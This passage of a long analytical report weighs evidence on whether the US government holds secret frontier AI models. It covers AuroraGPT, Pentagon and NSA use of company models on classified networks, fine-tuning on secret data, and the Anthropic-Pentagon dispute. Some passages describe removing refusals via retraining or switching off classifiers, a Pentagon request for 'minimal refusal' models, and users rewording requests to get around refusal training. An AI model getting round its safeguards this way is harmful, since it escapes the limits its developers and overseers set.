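Mula-7B scored 47.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. Random guessing would score about 25%, and OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023. Mula-7B did about as well as a small open model that the Allen Institute for AI trained on the same data, so its low score seems to be due to its small size rather than a problem with Intel's software.

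A shortage of chips doesn't explain why these models are so small. *AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025) reports that Aurora has 10,624 nodes with six Intel chips each. In theory, that is equivalent to about 29,000 H100s. Argonne reached about 10^19 operations a second when it trained the weather model on nearly the whole machine. If a language model ran at the same speed, a 10^26 FLOP run would take a little under four months. AuroraGPT-7B ran on 64 nodes, less than 1% of Aurora.

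Foreman calls training on this scale "incredibly difficult in practice". The hardware was new, the usual AI software didn't fully support it, and other scientists' jobs could slow down the shared file system. The US government has openly owned enough chips for a very large training run without producing a frontier model. But AuroraGPT was a pilot project for scientists, and a secret military project would presumably get more staff, better-supported chips and its own machine. AuroraGPT's small size is therefore only weak evidence about what such a project could do.

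Argonne now runs AuroraGPT for outside researchers. TechIntelPro's *Argonne Launches AI Inference Service for Open Science* (2026) lists AuroraGPT beside Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, all of which anyone can download.

### The Pentagon's "own" language models

In March 2026, after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, news reports said the department was developing its own language models. These reports are based on a Bloomberg interview with Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* quotes him as saying that the department was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs into the appropriate government-owned environments" and that engineering work had begun.

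In that sentence, the government owns the environments, meaning the computers and networks the models would run on. A summary of TechCrunch's *The Pentagon is developing alternatives to Anthropic, report says* changed this to "multiple government-owned large language models".

The other reports suggest that the Pentagon was installing existing models. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) refers to efforts to install a different model. eWeek named OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok as candidates, and heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reported that the replacements probably included OpenAI's services on Amazon's cloud. In the same week, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said that the Pentagon had already deployed OpenAI's models and would add others, starting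 with Gemini. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* (2026) reports his view that the four leading companies' models were largely interchangeable.

So the Pentagon was putting companies' models on government computers, which is version 2. Defense One reported that Michael had also told reporters the department's leaders were alarmed at depending so heavily on one software provider with no alternative. Their alarm would be odd if they had a comparable model of their own ready for general use. This is weaker evidence against a model inside a special access programme, because the Pentagon couldn't have moved thousands of Claude users onto it without revealing that it existed.

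In April, Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026) described VictorBot as a model trained on internal information from the wars in Ukraine and Iran. According to IBTimes UK, soldiers post questions and experiences on a forum, and VictorBot reads the posts, writes an answer and cites the threads it used. This sounds like retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents when a question comes in and passes them to a model. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so the Army could do it with anybody's model. The Army may also have fine-tuned a model.

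In March the Army announced Project Aria, which is meant to build AI models and tools for soldiers' practical problems. Smack Technologies has raised $32 million to train military AI on combat data. But Sherman Williams, who invests in defence start-ups, told Defense One that the new companies "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI". He said they adapt open models for classified settings and for places without a network connection. He thinks a model that is 85% as capable is more useful to troops than a better one in a data centre they can't reach.

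### The Genesis Mission after one year

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a national AI project that the US government has announced. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it through its 17 national laboratories and aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

In its first year the mission launched 297 research projects at 369 institutions and "deployed its first SI supercomputer", according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). The supercomputer is Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. SI stands for Super Intelligence, a term the department now uses where its earlier Genesis pages used "AI", so it is not evidence of what the models running on Lux can do.

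The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* announced two larger machines for Argonne: Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, due in 2026, and Solstice, with 100,000. A Blackwell chip is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so Solstice could in theory complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about two weeks. Nvidia has since spoken of using its newer Vera Rubin chips, which would make Solstice faster. In mid-2026, Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* still described both machines as in the early stages of development.

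The mission's first open general research model is Genesis-Science-1, or GS1. Arcee AI (2026), the company developing it, said in July that it would obtain the computing, prepare the data and do the pretraining and later training. The national laboratories would supply scientific material, set realistic tasks and check the results. Bennet (2026) reported in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* that the Department of Energy was still inviting contributions for the pretraining stage in August. The plan is to let anyone download the finished model, so GS1 would be a public model built by a company with government help.

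Genesis researchers also use the companies' existing models. At a demonstration in July, officials showed a platform on which a user picks a model, gets an access key and starts work without a separate purchase. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* says the available models include frontier models. The national laboratories have built tools, scientific datasets and a shared login around the models.

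Much of the promised money and equipment comes from outside the Department of Energy. Other agencies have committed more than $5 billion. The Pentagon alone was on track for over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*. Industry's commitments of computing, model access and similar help rose from more than $800 million in July to $2.5 billion by November. In October the Department of Energy announced another $159 million for research projects, which *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) lists alongside awards for young researchers.

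The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's new AI and quantum office, which was to set up several AI supercomputers, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs 'a lot more' funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* quotes the mission's director, Darío Gil, as saying "we're limited".

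Lawmakers still hadn't agreed on a final figure in late November 2026, and temporary funding at the previous year's level was due to run out on 11 December. In October, a leading House appropriator had said he expected the full energy bill to pass before that date, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*. Gil has also had to deny reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). A public argument over a few hundred million dollars would be surprising if the department already had a frontier model, but it isn't evidence of what the intelligence agencies spend.

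### Aires Tide and the classified part of Genesis

One early product of the mission is Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that manages nuclear weapons. Its staff designed the vehicle with AI and two supercomputers, Venado and El Capitan, and made it with 3D printing. In May 2026 they dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over a test range in Utah, and both tests succeeded.

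NNSA (2026) claims that Aires Tide was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. It doesn't describe the project it used for comparison, or separate the contribution of AI from that of 3D printing, which can save a lot of time and money without AI. It also doesn't name the AI models involved. Aires Tide is a reasonable example of AI in weapons engineering, but the NNSA could have built it with specialised tools, a company's model or both.

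According to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026), the NNSA is also responsible for classified AI development within Genesis. If an acknowledged American programme contained a secret general-purpose model, the NNSA's laboratories would be a likely place for it, because they have large computers and staff with the necessary clearances. There is no public evidence that they have trained one. But outsiders have little chance of seeing what runs on those computers, so the lack of evidence lowers the probability of version 1 only slightly.

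## Company models on classified networks

American agencies have had companies' models on classified networks since 2024. These models have usually arrived weeks or months after the public versions. The companies have adjusted some of them for military and intelligence work, mostly by changing which requests the models will answer and which tasks they do well.

### How a model gets there

A finished model is essentially a large file of parameters, also called weights, plus the software that runs it. At one byte per parameter, the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Thirteen H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the model, though serving thousands of people takes many more. An agency can therefore run a frontier model with a tiny fraction of the 30,000 chips it would need to train one.

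The company or its cloud partner copies the weights into a data centre that the government has accredited for classified work. Such data centres are older than ChatGPT. Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened one for top-secret data in 2014 and another for secret data in 2017, according to AWS's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025*. The Pentagon grades them by Impact Level (IL). IL5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, IL6 covers secret data, and IL7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

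When Microsoft installed GPT-4 for the intelligence agencies in May 2024, it used a data centre with no internet connection and a network that only the government could reach. About 10,000 people could in theory use the model. William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, told Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, that the model was static. It could read a secret file that a user gave it, but the file didn't change its parameters, so the next user couldn't extract the contents from the model. When AWS put Claude on its top-secret cloud, it promised not to keep customers' material or share it with the companies that make the models, according to AWS News' *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2025).

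Officials then have to approve the system. Microsoft's GPT-4 service went live on 2 May 2024, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it. Approval for top-secret work came in January 2025, when FedScoop reported that agencies could use the newer GPT-4o. The Pentagon has its own approval process and did not clear the service for secret data until early February, according to Microsoft (2025).

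The company may also change the model's usage rules. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) reported that the consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help rank targets for drone strikes. Some refusals come from the model's training, and removing them takes more training. Others come from classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers, which the company can adjust or switch off without retraining the model. According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, Claude Gov had both kinds of safeguard, and Anthropic engineers helped to run it. A government version may therefore have different limits from the public one without being unrestricted.

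Updates require repeating much of this work. A company can replace a model on the internet overnight, but on an isolated network somebody has to bring in the new weights and test them there.

### How old the classified copies are

The first classified copy was more than a year behind the public release. Later ones arrived much sooner.

| Model | Public release | On a classified cloud | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
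| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024, before approval | Nearly 14 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2025, top secret | 8 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version | October 2024 | January 2025, top secret | Just under 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2025, secret | About 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | January 2026, secret and top secret | 5 weeks |

The Sonnet 4.5 on the secret cloud was a Claude Gov version, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025). GPT-5.2 had the shortest delay between public and classified release. Microsoft (2025) introduced it to ordinary business customers on 11 December, and Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026) followed on 15 January. Delays probably fell because officials had already approved the service, so Microsoft only had to add a model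 to it.

The delay on arrival is the *smallest* gap that users experience, because the copy keeps ageing until somebody replaces it. Just before a replacement, its age is

age = delay on arrival + time since it was installed.

*Azure Government* (Sanfilippo, 2024), a guide updated in August 2026, still listed GPT-5.2 as the model on Microsoft's secret and top-secret clouds. If that was right, the model was five weeks old when it reached those clouds and eight months old by the time of the update. The guide may have missed a newer model, and other suppliers may have had something newer. In September, Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced the GPT-5.6 models for its government cloud but did not mention the secret or top-secret clouds.

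Unclassified government clouds can get new models much sooner. AWS (2026) made Claude Fable 5.1 available on GovCloud, its cloud for regulated and government customers, on 1 September 2026, the day Anthropic released it to the public. Access isn't always that fast. AWSInsider's *AWS Expands Reach of Latest Claude Sonnet 'Most Intelligent' AI Model* (2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5 reached ordinary AWS customers in September 2025 but GovCloud only in November. Still, the same-day release of Fable 5.1 suggests that isolation and approval cause much of the delay on classified networks.

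All these dates come from companies advertising to many agencies at once. A single agency might get a model earlier under an unannounced private arrangement. The dates are good evidence that governments use company models (version 2), but they can't rule out early access for a few officials (version 3). Microsoft says government customers pressed it for faster access to GPT-5.2, which is slight evidence against a better state-built model (version 1).

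### From four prototypes to eight companies

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national-security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each contract was worth up to $200 million, but Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that the Pentagon had committed only $2 million under OpenAI's by about March 2026. OpenAI had earned $3.5 million from another contract, to train Cyber Command staff to use its software.

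GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, opened that December to more than three million staff and contractors. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reports that over 1.3 million people had used it by May 2026 and entered tens of millions of prompts. That is an average of roughly 15 to 75 prompts per person in five months, so many users can't have relied on it much.

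On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a version of xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). It had planned to add Claude too, but the dispute with Anthropic prevented this. ChatGPT Mil offers chat, file handling and custom assistants for planning, logistics and administrative tasks such as filling in travel forms. All three products are approved for IL5, which does not cover classified information, so GenAI.mil is a very large military AI system that handles only unclassified material.

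Companies needed separate agreements for classified networks. In February 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told company executives that the military wanted their models at every level of classification. The Pentagon also wanted fewer restrictions on use, according to Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*. On 27 February, OpenAI agreed to classified use of its models.

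On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements covering IL6 and IL7. Some reports list seven companies and others eight, because the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours after its first announcement. Its corrected statement names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is on the list because it had taken over xAI.

Not all of the eight companies supply a frontier model. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide much of the computing on which other companies' models run. Nvidia's agreement centres on Nemotron, a family of open models that the Pentagon can inspect and modify. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, hadn't released any model when it signed, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

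The announcement did not mean that all of this was running. Breaking Defense reported in *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) that some companies were still finalising their contracts and that the Pentagon gave no start dates or prices. Two months later, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department wasn't telling Congress or the public how it used the tools.

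### What the contracts say about custom work

The best evidence about custom work comes from documents obtained through a public records lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of them, covering the four 2025 contracts and their later amendments. The Pentagon blacked out many passages, and the documents include only one contract for classified networks, OpenAI's.

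The four companies agreed to provide their best language models and build prototypes for uses such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The contracts call for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models", so the companies would adjust their models as the military tried them out. OpenAI's February amendment also lets the company place engineers with military units, including those in war zones.

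The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets and brief them on missions and threats. The companies would brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and what might come next, and would help it foresee the risks of upcoming models so that it could "avoid strategic surprise". The Pentagon wanted these briefings, which is modest evidence against version 1, though the office that signed the contracts might not know about a model in a special access programme.

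The contracts are also relevant to version 5, in which the state directs what companies develop. One stated purpose of the Pentagon's briefings was to inform the companies' development and release of technology. That gives officials a way to influence the companies' plans, but it isn't an order to train a particular model. Later amendments added work for the companies, but the Pentagon blacked out the descriptions. The amendments could include such an order, though ordinary customisation is a simpler explanation.

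One document requires testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models with "minimal refusal rates" for national-security uses. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed this wording in a draft and removed it when the company objected. The Pentagon says the phrase isn't in any active contract with OpenAI.

The documents leave some doubt. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and nothing on the released version marks it as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it wasn't final. Neither side has released the final text. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't a disinterested party, but the documents came from the government.)

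It is fairly clear that someone at the Pentagon wanted a more compliant model, but not that OpenAI supplied one. OpenAI's later contract for classified networks has the same heading about Mission Models, but the text below it is blacked out. The company probably does some custom work under that heading, but the public can't tell what it is.

### The plan to train on secret data

A model that reads a secret report and a model that has *trained* on it are very different. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies do the training. It cited a defence official. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises the plan as follows:

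- A company would train a copy of an existing model, producing a version for military use only.
- The work would take place in an accredited data centre, where the copy and the classified data would be together.
- The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Company staff would see it only in rare cases, and only with a security clearance.
- Before using secret material, the Pentagon would test the method on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

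It is less clear who would own the trained weights. They would contain some of the secrets, so the company presumably couldn't take them back to its own offices.

The military had already trained older image-recognition models on classified data. Doing the same with general-purpose language models would be new, and MIT Technology Review described its report as the first known sign of this. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* also treated the training as a plan. There is no good public evidence that it has begun, but it could have started without an announcement, since an adapted copy of an existing model needs no new contractor or building.

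### What fine-tuning can and can't add

Fine-tuning on secret data could improve a model in three ways. It could add knowledge, such as the code names and technical details of a foreign missile. It could make the model better at a particular task, such as writing an intelligence summary in the correct format or reading a type of radar image. Or it could reduce refusals, if the training examples include answers to requests the model used to decline.

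None of these improves the model's general ability, which comes from pretraining and later reasoning training. A thousand reports about missiles would do little to help it prove a theorem. Training too heavily on one subject can even make a model worse at others.

The amounts of computing are also very different. Suppose an agency fine-tunes the trillion-parameter model on one billion fragments of secret text, roughly the contents of 7,500 long books. The rule of thumb gives

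6 × 10^12 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP,

which is about 1/17,000 of the original training run. Five hundred H100s could finish in about eight hours. An agency could do this quietly, but it would be adding a thin layer to a model that a company had already built.

One exception is that an agency might raise a model's general ability by using vast computing power to train it on difficult problems with checkable answers. This would be close in cost and difficulty to the companies' own research, and access to secret documents would give the agency little advantage.

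A model that refuses fewer requests can seem more intelligent. Suppose an official asks two copies of the same model to plan a cyberattack, and only the government copy answers. The official may honestly report that the military's AI can do things the public's can't, but the public copy may have the same ability and refuse the request. Reports of more powerful government AI are weak evidence for version 1 unless they rule out this explanation.

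Customisation can also make it harder for an agency to switch models. When a better public model appears, the agency has to repeat its fine-tuning on the new one or stay with the old, and so might fall further behind the public frontier. The CIA's technology chief told Bajak in 2024 that the CIA was trying all the major models without committing to any, partly because they kept overtaking one another.

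### A model that knows too much

Training one model on everything the government knows could weaken security. Agencies divide secret information into compartments, each open only to people who need it for their work. If a model were trained on ten compartments, anyone who could question it might learn information from all ten, even though perhaps no analyst is allowed to see more than two or three.

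John Beieler, who led AI work at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, told Bajak that it wasn't possible to delete a piece of information from a language model and guarantee that it was gone. The agency could train the model not to answer questions about certain subjects, but users often find wordings that get around such training. A spy with access to the model, or a copy of its weights, would be more dangerous than a spy with one analyst's files.

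An agency could train a separate model for each compartment, but then no model could connect facts from different compartments, which is much of what officials would want from such a system. Training a model for every combination of access would be impractical, because ten compartments allow 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 combinations.

Retrieval avoids most of the problem, because the model never trains on secrets and the software can limit it to documents the user may see. The software can also show which document an answer came from, which the CIA's technology chief said his analysts needed to know with certainty. Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of Ask Sage, told Fortune that the market for helping government use AI securely was probably worth $2 billion, though he has an interest in a high figure.

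The objection makes a single model trained on all American secrets unlikely. It is much weaker against a model trained for one programme, because all of that model's users have access to the same compartment. It also barely applies to version 1, because a government could pretrain a frontier model entirely on public data, as the companies largely do, and let it look up secrets only when a user with the right access asks.

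## Unreleased company models and who gets to use them

AI companies usually have better models than the public can use, because they test and improve a new model for weeks or months before releasing it. American agencies have had early access to some of these models, often at the same time as private firms. Officials have worked hard to get and keep that access, which is evidence on whether the government has anything better.

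### How far ahead the companies are

A company's staff can start using a model once its training ends. According to the America First Policy Institute, engineers then spend weeks teaching it to refuse harmful requests, making it cheaper to run and improving it at important tasks. This fits the institute's estimate of a lead of about two months in early 2026.

A company's lead over its customers runs from the day its staff can use a model to the day customers can use an equally good one. Outsiders rarely know when staff got access, so they usually count from the announcement, which makes the lead look shorter. OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model in December 2024 and released it four months later, but its staff presumably had it before December.

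Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to about 50 partners in April 2026 and limited access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, so ordinary customers waited about two months for most of what Mythos could do.

They still can't get full abilities in hacking, biology and AI research, which are reduced in Fable. The unwire.hk article *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that even government security teams needed Anthropic's approval to use Mythos 5.2 in December. By then, Anthropic's restricted models had been ahead of its public ones in hacking for about eight months.

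OpenAI has held models back too. It released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with limits on its hacking features. Later that month, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by mid-November, so customers waited only weeks for a newer model. In October, OpenAI published mathematics papers written by a model it hadn't released. Because outsiders can check the proofs, the papers are better evidence of the model's ability than the company's own test scores.

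An AI researcher who says that much better models already exist may therefore be right. But those models are in the companies' own data centres, and they are months, rather than decades, ahead of public models.

### Who got Mythos

Soon after the release of Mythos Preview, Axios reported that about 40 organisations had access and that Anthropic had named only 12 of them. The NSA was among the unnamed organisations. Its British counterparts said they had access through the UK's AI Security Institute. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* adds that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had the model, but CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure, did not.

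Private firms also had access to Mythos Preview. Booz Allen, a consulting firm with many government clients, said one of its analysts used the model to review eight working systems in 12 days. Reviews of that size used to take a larger team several months. Between April and July, some of the organisations with access reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws. They counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed.

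Mythos is a clear example of version 3, because the NSA was using a model that the public couldn't use. But having access didn't put the NSA ahead of Anthropic, or of a consulting firm with the same access.

The NSA's access also depended on decisions made outside the agency. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 when Anthropic switched it off in response to the Commerce Department's export controls (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

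### The pre-release review

In May 2026 President Trump scrapped a draft executive order that would have required AI companies to submit new models for a 90-day government review. On 2 June he issued a milder one, Executive Order 14409. Under it, companies can voluntarily let the government test a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. Defense One reports that the NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other offices. The decision is based on classified tests of hacking ability.

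The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these reviews. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that it didn't disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. The tests and thresholds are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the framework is unclassified but the White House hasn't published it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft.

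It is also unclear how much access the government gets in practice. In June, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for review and that the White House wanted Meta to do the same. But in late August, the NSA's deputy director didn't name the companies involved or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are exempt.

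Even if the review works as intended, the companies' own staff would use each model first. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January, offers it to the government on 1 March, gives it to trusted partners on 31 March and releases it to the public on 31 May. The government would get access two months after the company and three months before the public. These dates are invented, but the sequence follows from the executive order.

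The America First Policy Institute objects that a company could keep its best model for its own staff and leave officials unaware of it, because the 30-day window applies only to models the company plans to share with outsiders. According to some reports, a successor to Mythos finished training in late June. The June export controls didn't cover it, because the Commerce Department's letter reportedly named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute also says the government can't see what Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, is developing, because the company has never released a model.

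The institute wants companies to disclose any model that beats their previous best, whatever its stage of development. It is campaigning for more government access, so it has a reason to emphasise how little officials can see. It also can't know everything that companies tell the NSA in private. The order does let companies and officials discuss whether models still in development qualify. The institute concedes that these discussions might include testing the models, though the order doesn't make that clear.

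A separate White House accord with the leading companies may bring some outside scrutiny. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. Officials might learn something from the auditors, but that wouldn't let the NSA use the models.

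### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

According to Anthropic's court petition, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September, it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports this account from the petition.

Pentagon officials say that Anthropic first gave them 25 pages of restrictions. After months of argument, two restrictions remained. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans, or fully autonomous weapons that no human ultimately controlled. The company said that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. At a meeting in February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth replied that Raytheon doesn't dictate how the military uses its missiles, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but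 feuds and China may thwart it*, New York Times reporting reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the same day that he would have the company designated a supply-chain risk. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Formal notices of the designation came in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts on 9 March.

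Anthropic won in California, where Judge Rita Lin blocked one supply chain risk designation temporarily on 26 March and permanently on 27 August. She called it "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

Anthropic lost in Washington, where a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns what an "adversary" might do to a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic meant any harm.

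The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon worried that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). That worry makes sense only if troops were relying on Claude or were about to.

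The government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installing it, but the court still found a risk because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government kept using Claude Gov after the designation, but that the court didn't consider this important.

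The Pentagon found it hard to stop using Claude. In August, officials told The New York Times that nearly all military systems that used Claude had switched to other models, and that Maven no longer used Anthropic's tools. But in September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the move as unfinished. On 5 October, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that, according to several people who spoke to the BBC, staff had still been using Claude the previous week, including in operations against Iran, and it was embedded in Maven. A former senior defence official said there had been concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools.

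Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

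The dispute is also evidence against version 5, in which the state directs what companies develop. The government cut off Anthropic's federal business, threatened its other customers and briefly shut down its best models, but it couldn't make the company drop two contract terms. The Pentagon contract gave the government little financial leverage because it was worth at most $200 million, less than half a percent of the $47 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was on course for in May. On 8 October, two weeks after losing in Washington, the company announced rules that bar customers from using Claude to build software for targeting or fire control, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

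OpenAI, which agreed to supply the Pentagon after the break with Anthropic, says its contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes these limits from a statement OpenAI published in July. If the statement is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI close to those it had refused from Anthropic.

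### What the NSA and Cyber Command did

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but it kept using Mythos after the designation. Current and former officials told The New York Times that the agency had permission on an "experimental" basis. It was testing the defences of American military networks and looking for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report in June that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency.

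Senior NSA officials had argued that finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be much harder without Mythos. A recently departed senior official said that shutting it down would have been "unilateral disarmament". Another former official said that "panic set in" when the Pentagon realised it had barred itself from using Mythos.

General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, which carries out the military's hacking operations. He set up a joint task force to work out how to run companies' models safely on the most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relies on a Politico report that cited three people familiar with the effort. The immediate reason for the task force was that models such as Mythos could find flaws faster than the best human hackers.

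Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, told Axios that the command was building systems that could switch between models from any supplier, including an open Chinese model if its operators wanted one. He also said, "If we train a model to go hack an entire country", which suggests that the command may do some training of its own, though that could mean fine-tuning an existing model. Cyber Command first had dedicated funding for AI programmes in 2026, so it probably isn't running a large secret project that began years ago.

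Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted every model. He was partly following a presidential directive from June, which told defence and intelligence agencies to form close partnerships with industry, give their staff the most advanced models without delay and avoid depending on one supplier.

### Would an agency with something better behave this way?

If the NSA had a secret model better than Mythos, it would have less reason to fight for Mythos. The NSA is also one of the agencies that would benefit most from such a model, because hacking is central to its work. If an agency without a better model would act as the NSA did 80% of the time, and an agency with one only 8% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 0.1. The 5% starting estimate for version 1 would then fall to about 0.5%.

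That is too simple, because believers in a secret model have three reasonable replies.

**The officials who buy commercial models may not be cleared to know about a better one inside a special access programme.** This possibility makes ordinary purchases, such as the chatbots on GenAI.mil, very weak evidence against a secret model. The NSA's leaders are less likely to be unaware of one. Another agency could have built it and kept it from them, but that would mean withholding an excellent hacking tool from the people best able to use it. The former officials who spoke of panic and disarmament are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell what they were cleared to know. If a secret model exists, there is perhaps a 30% chance that the NSA officials who fought for Mythos didn't know about it.

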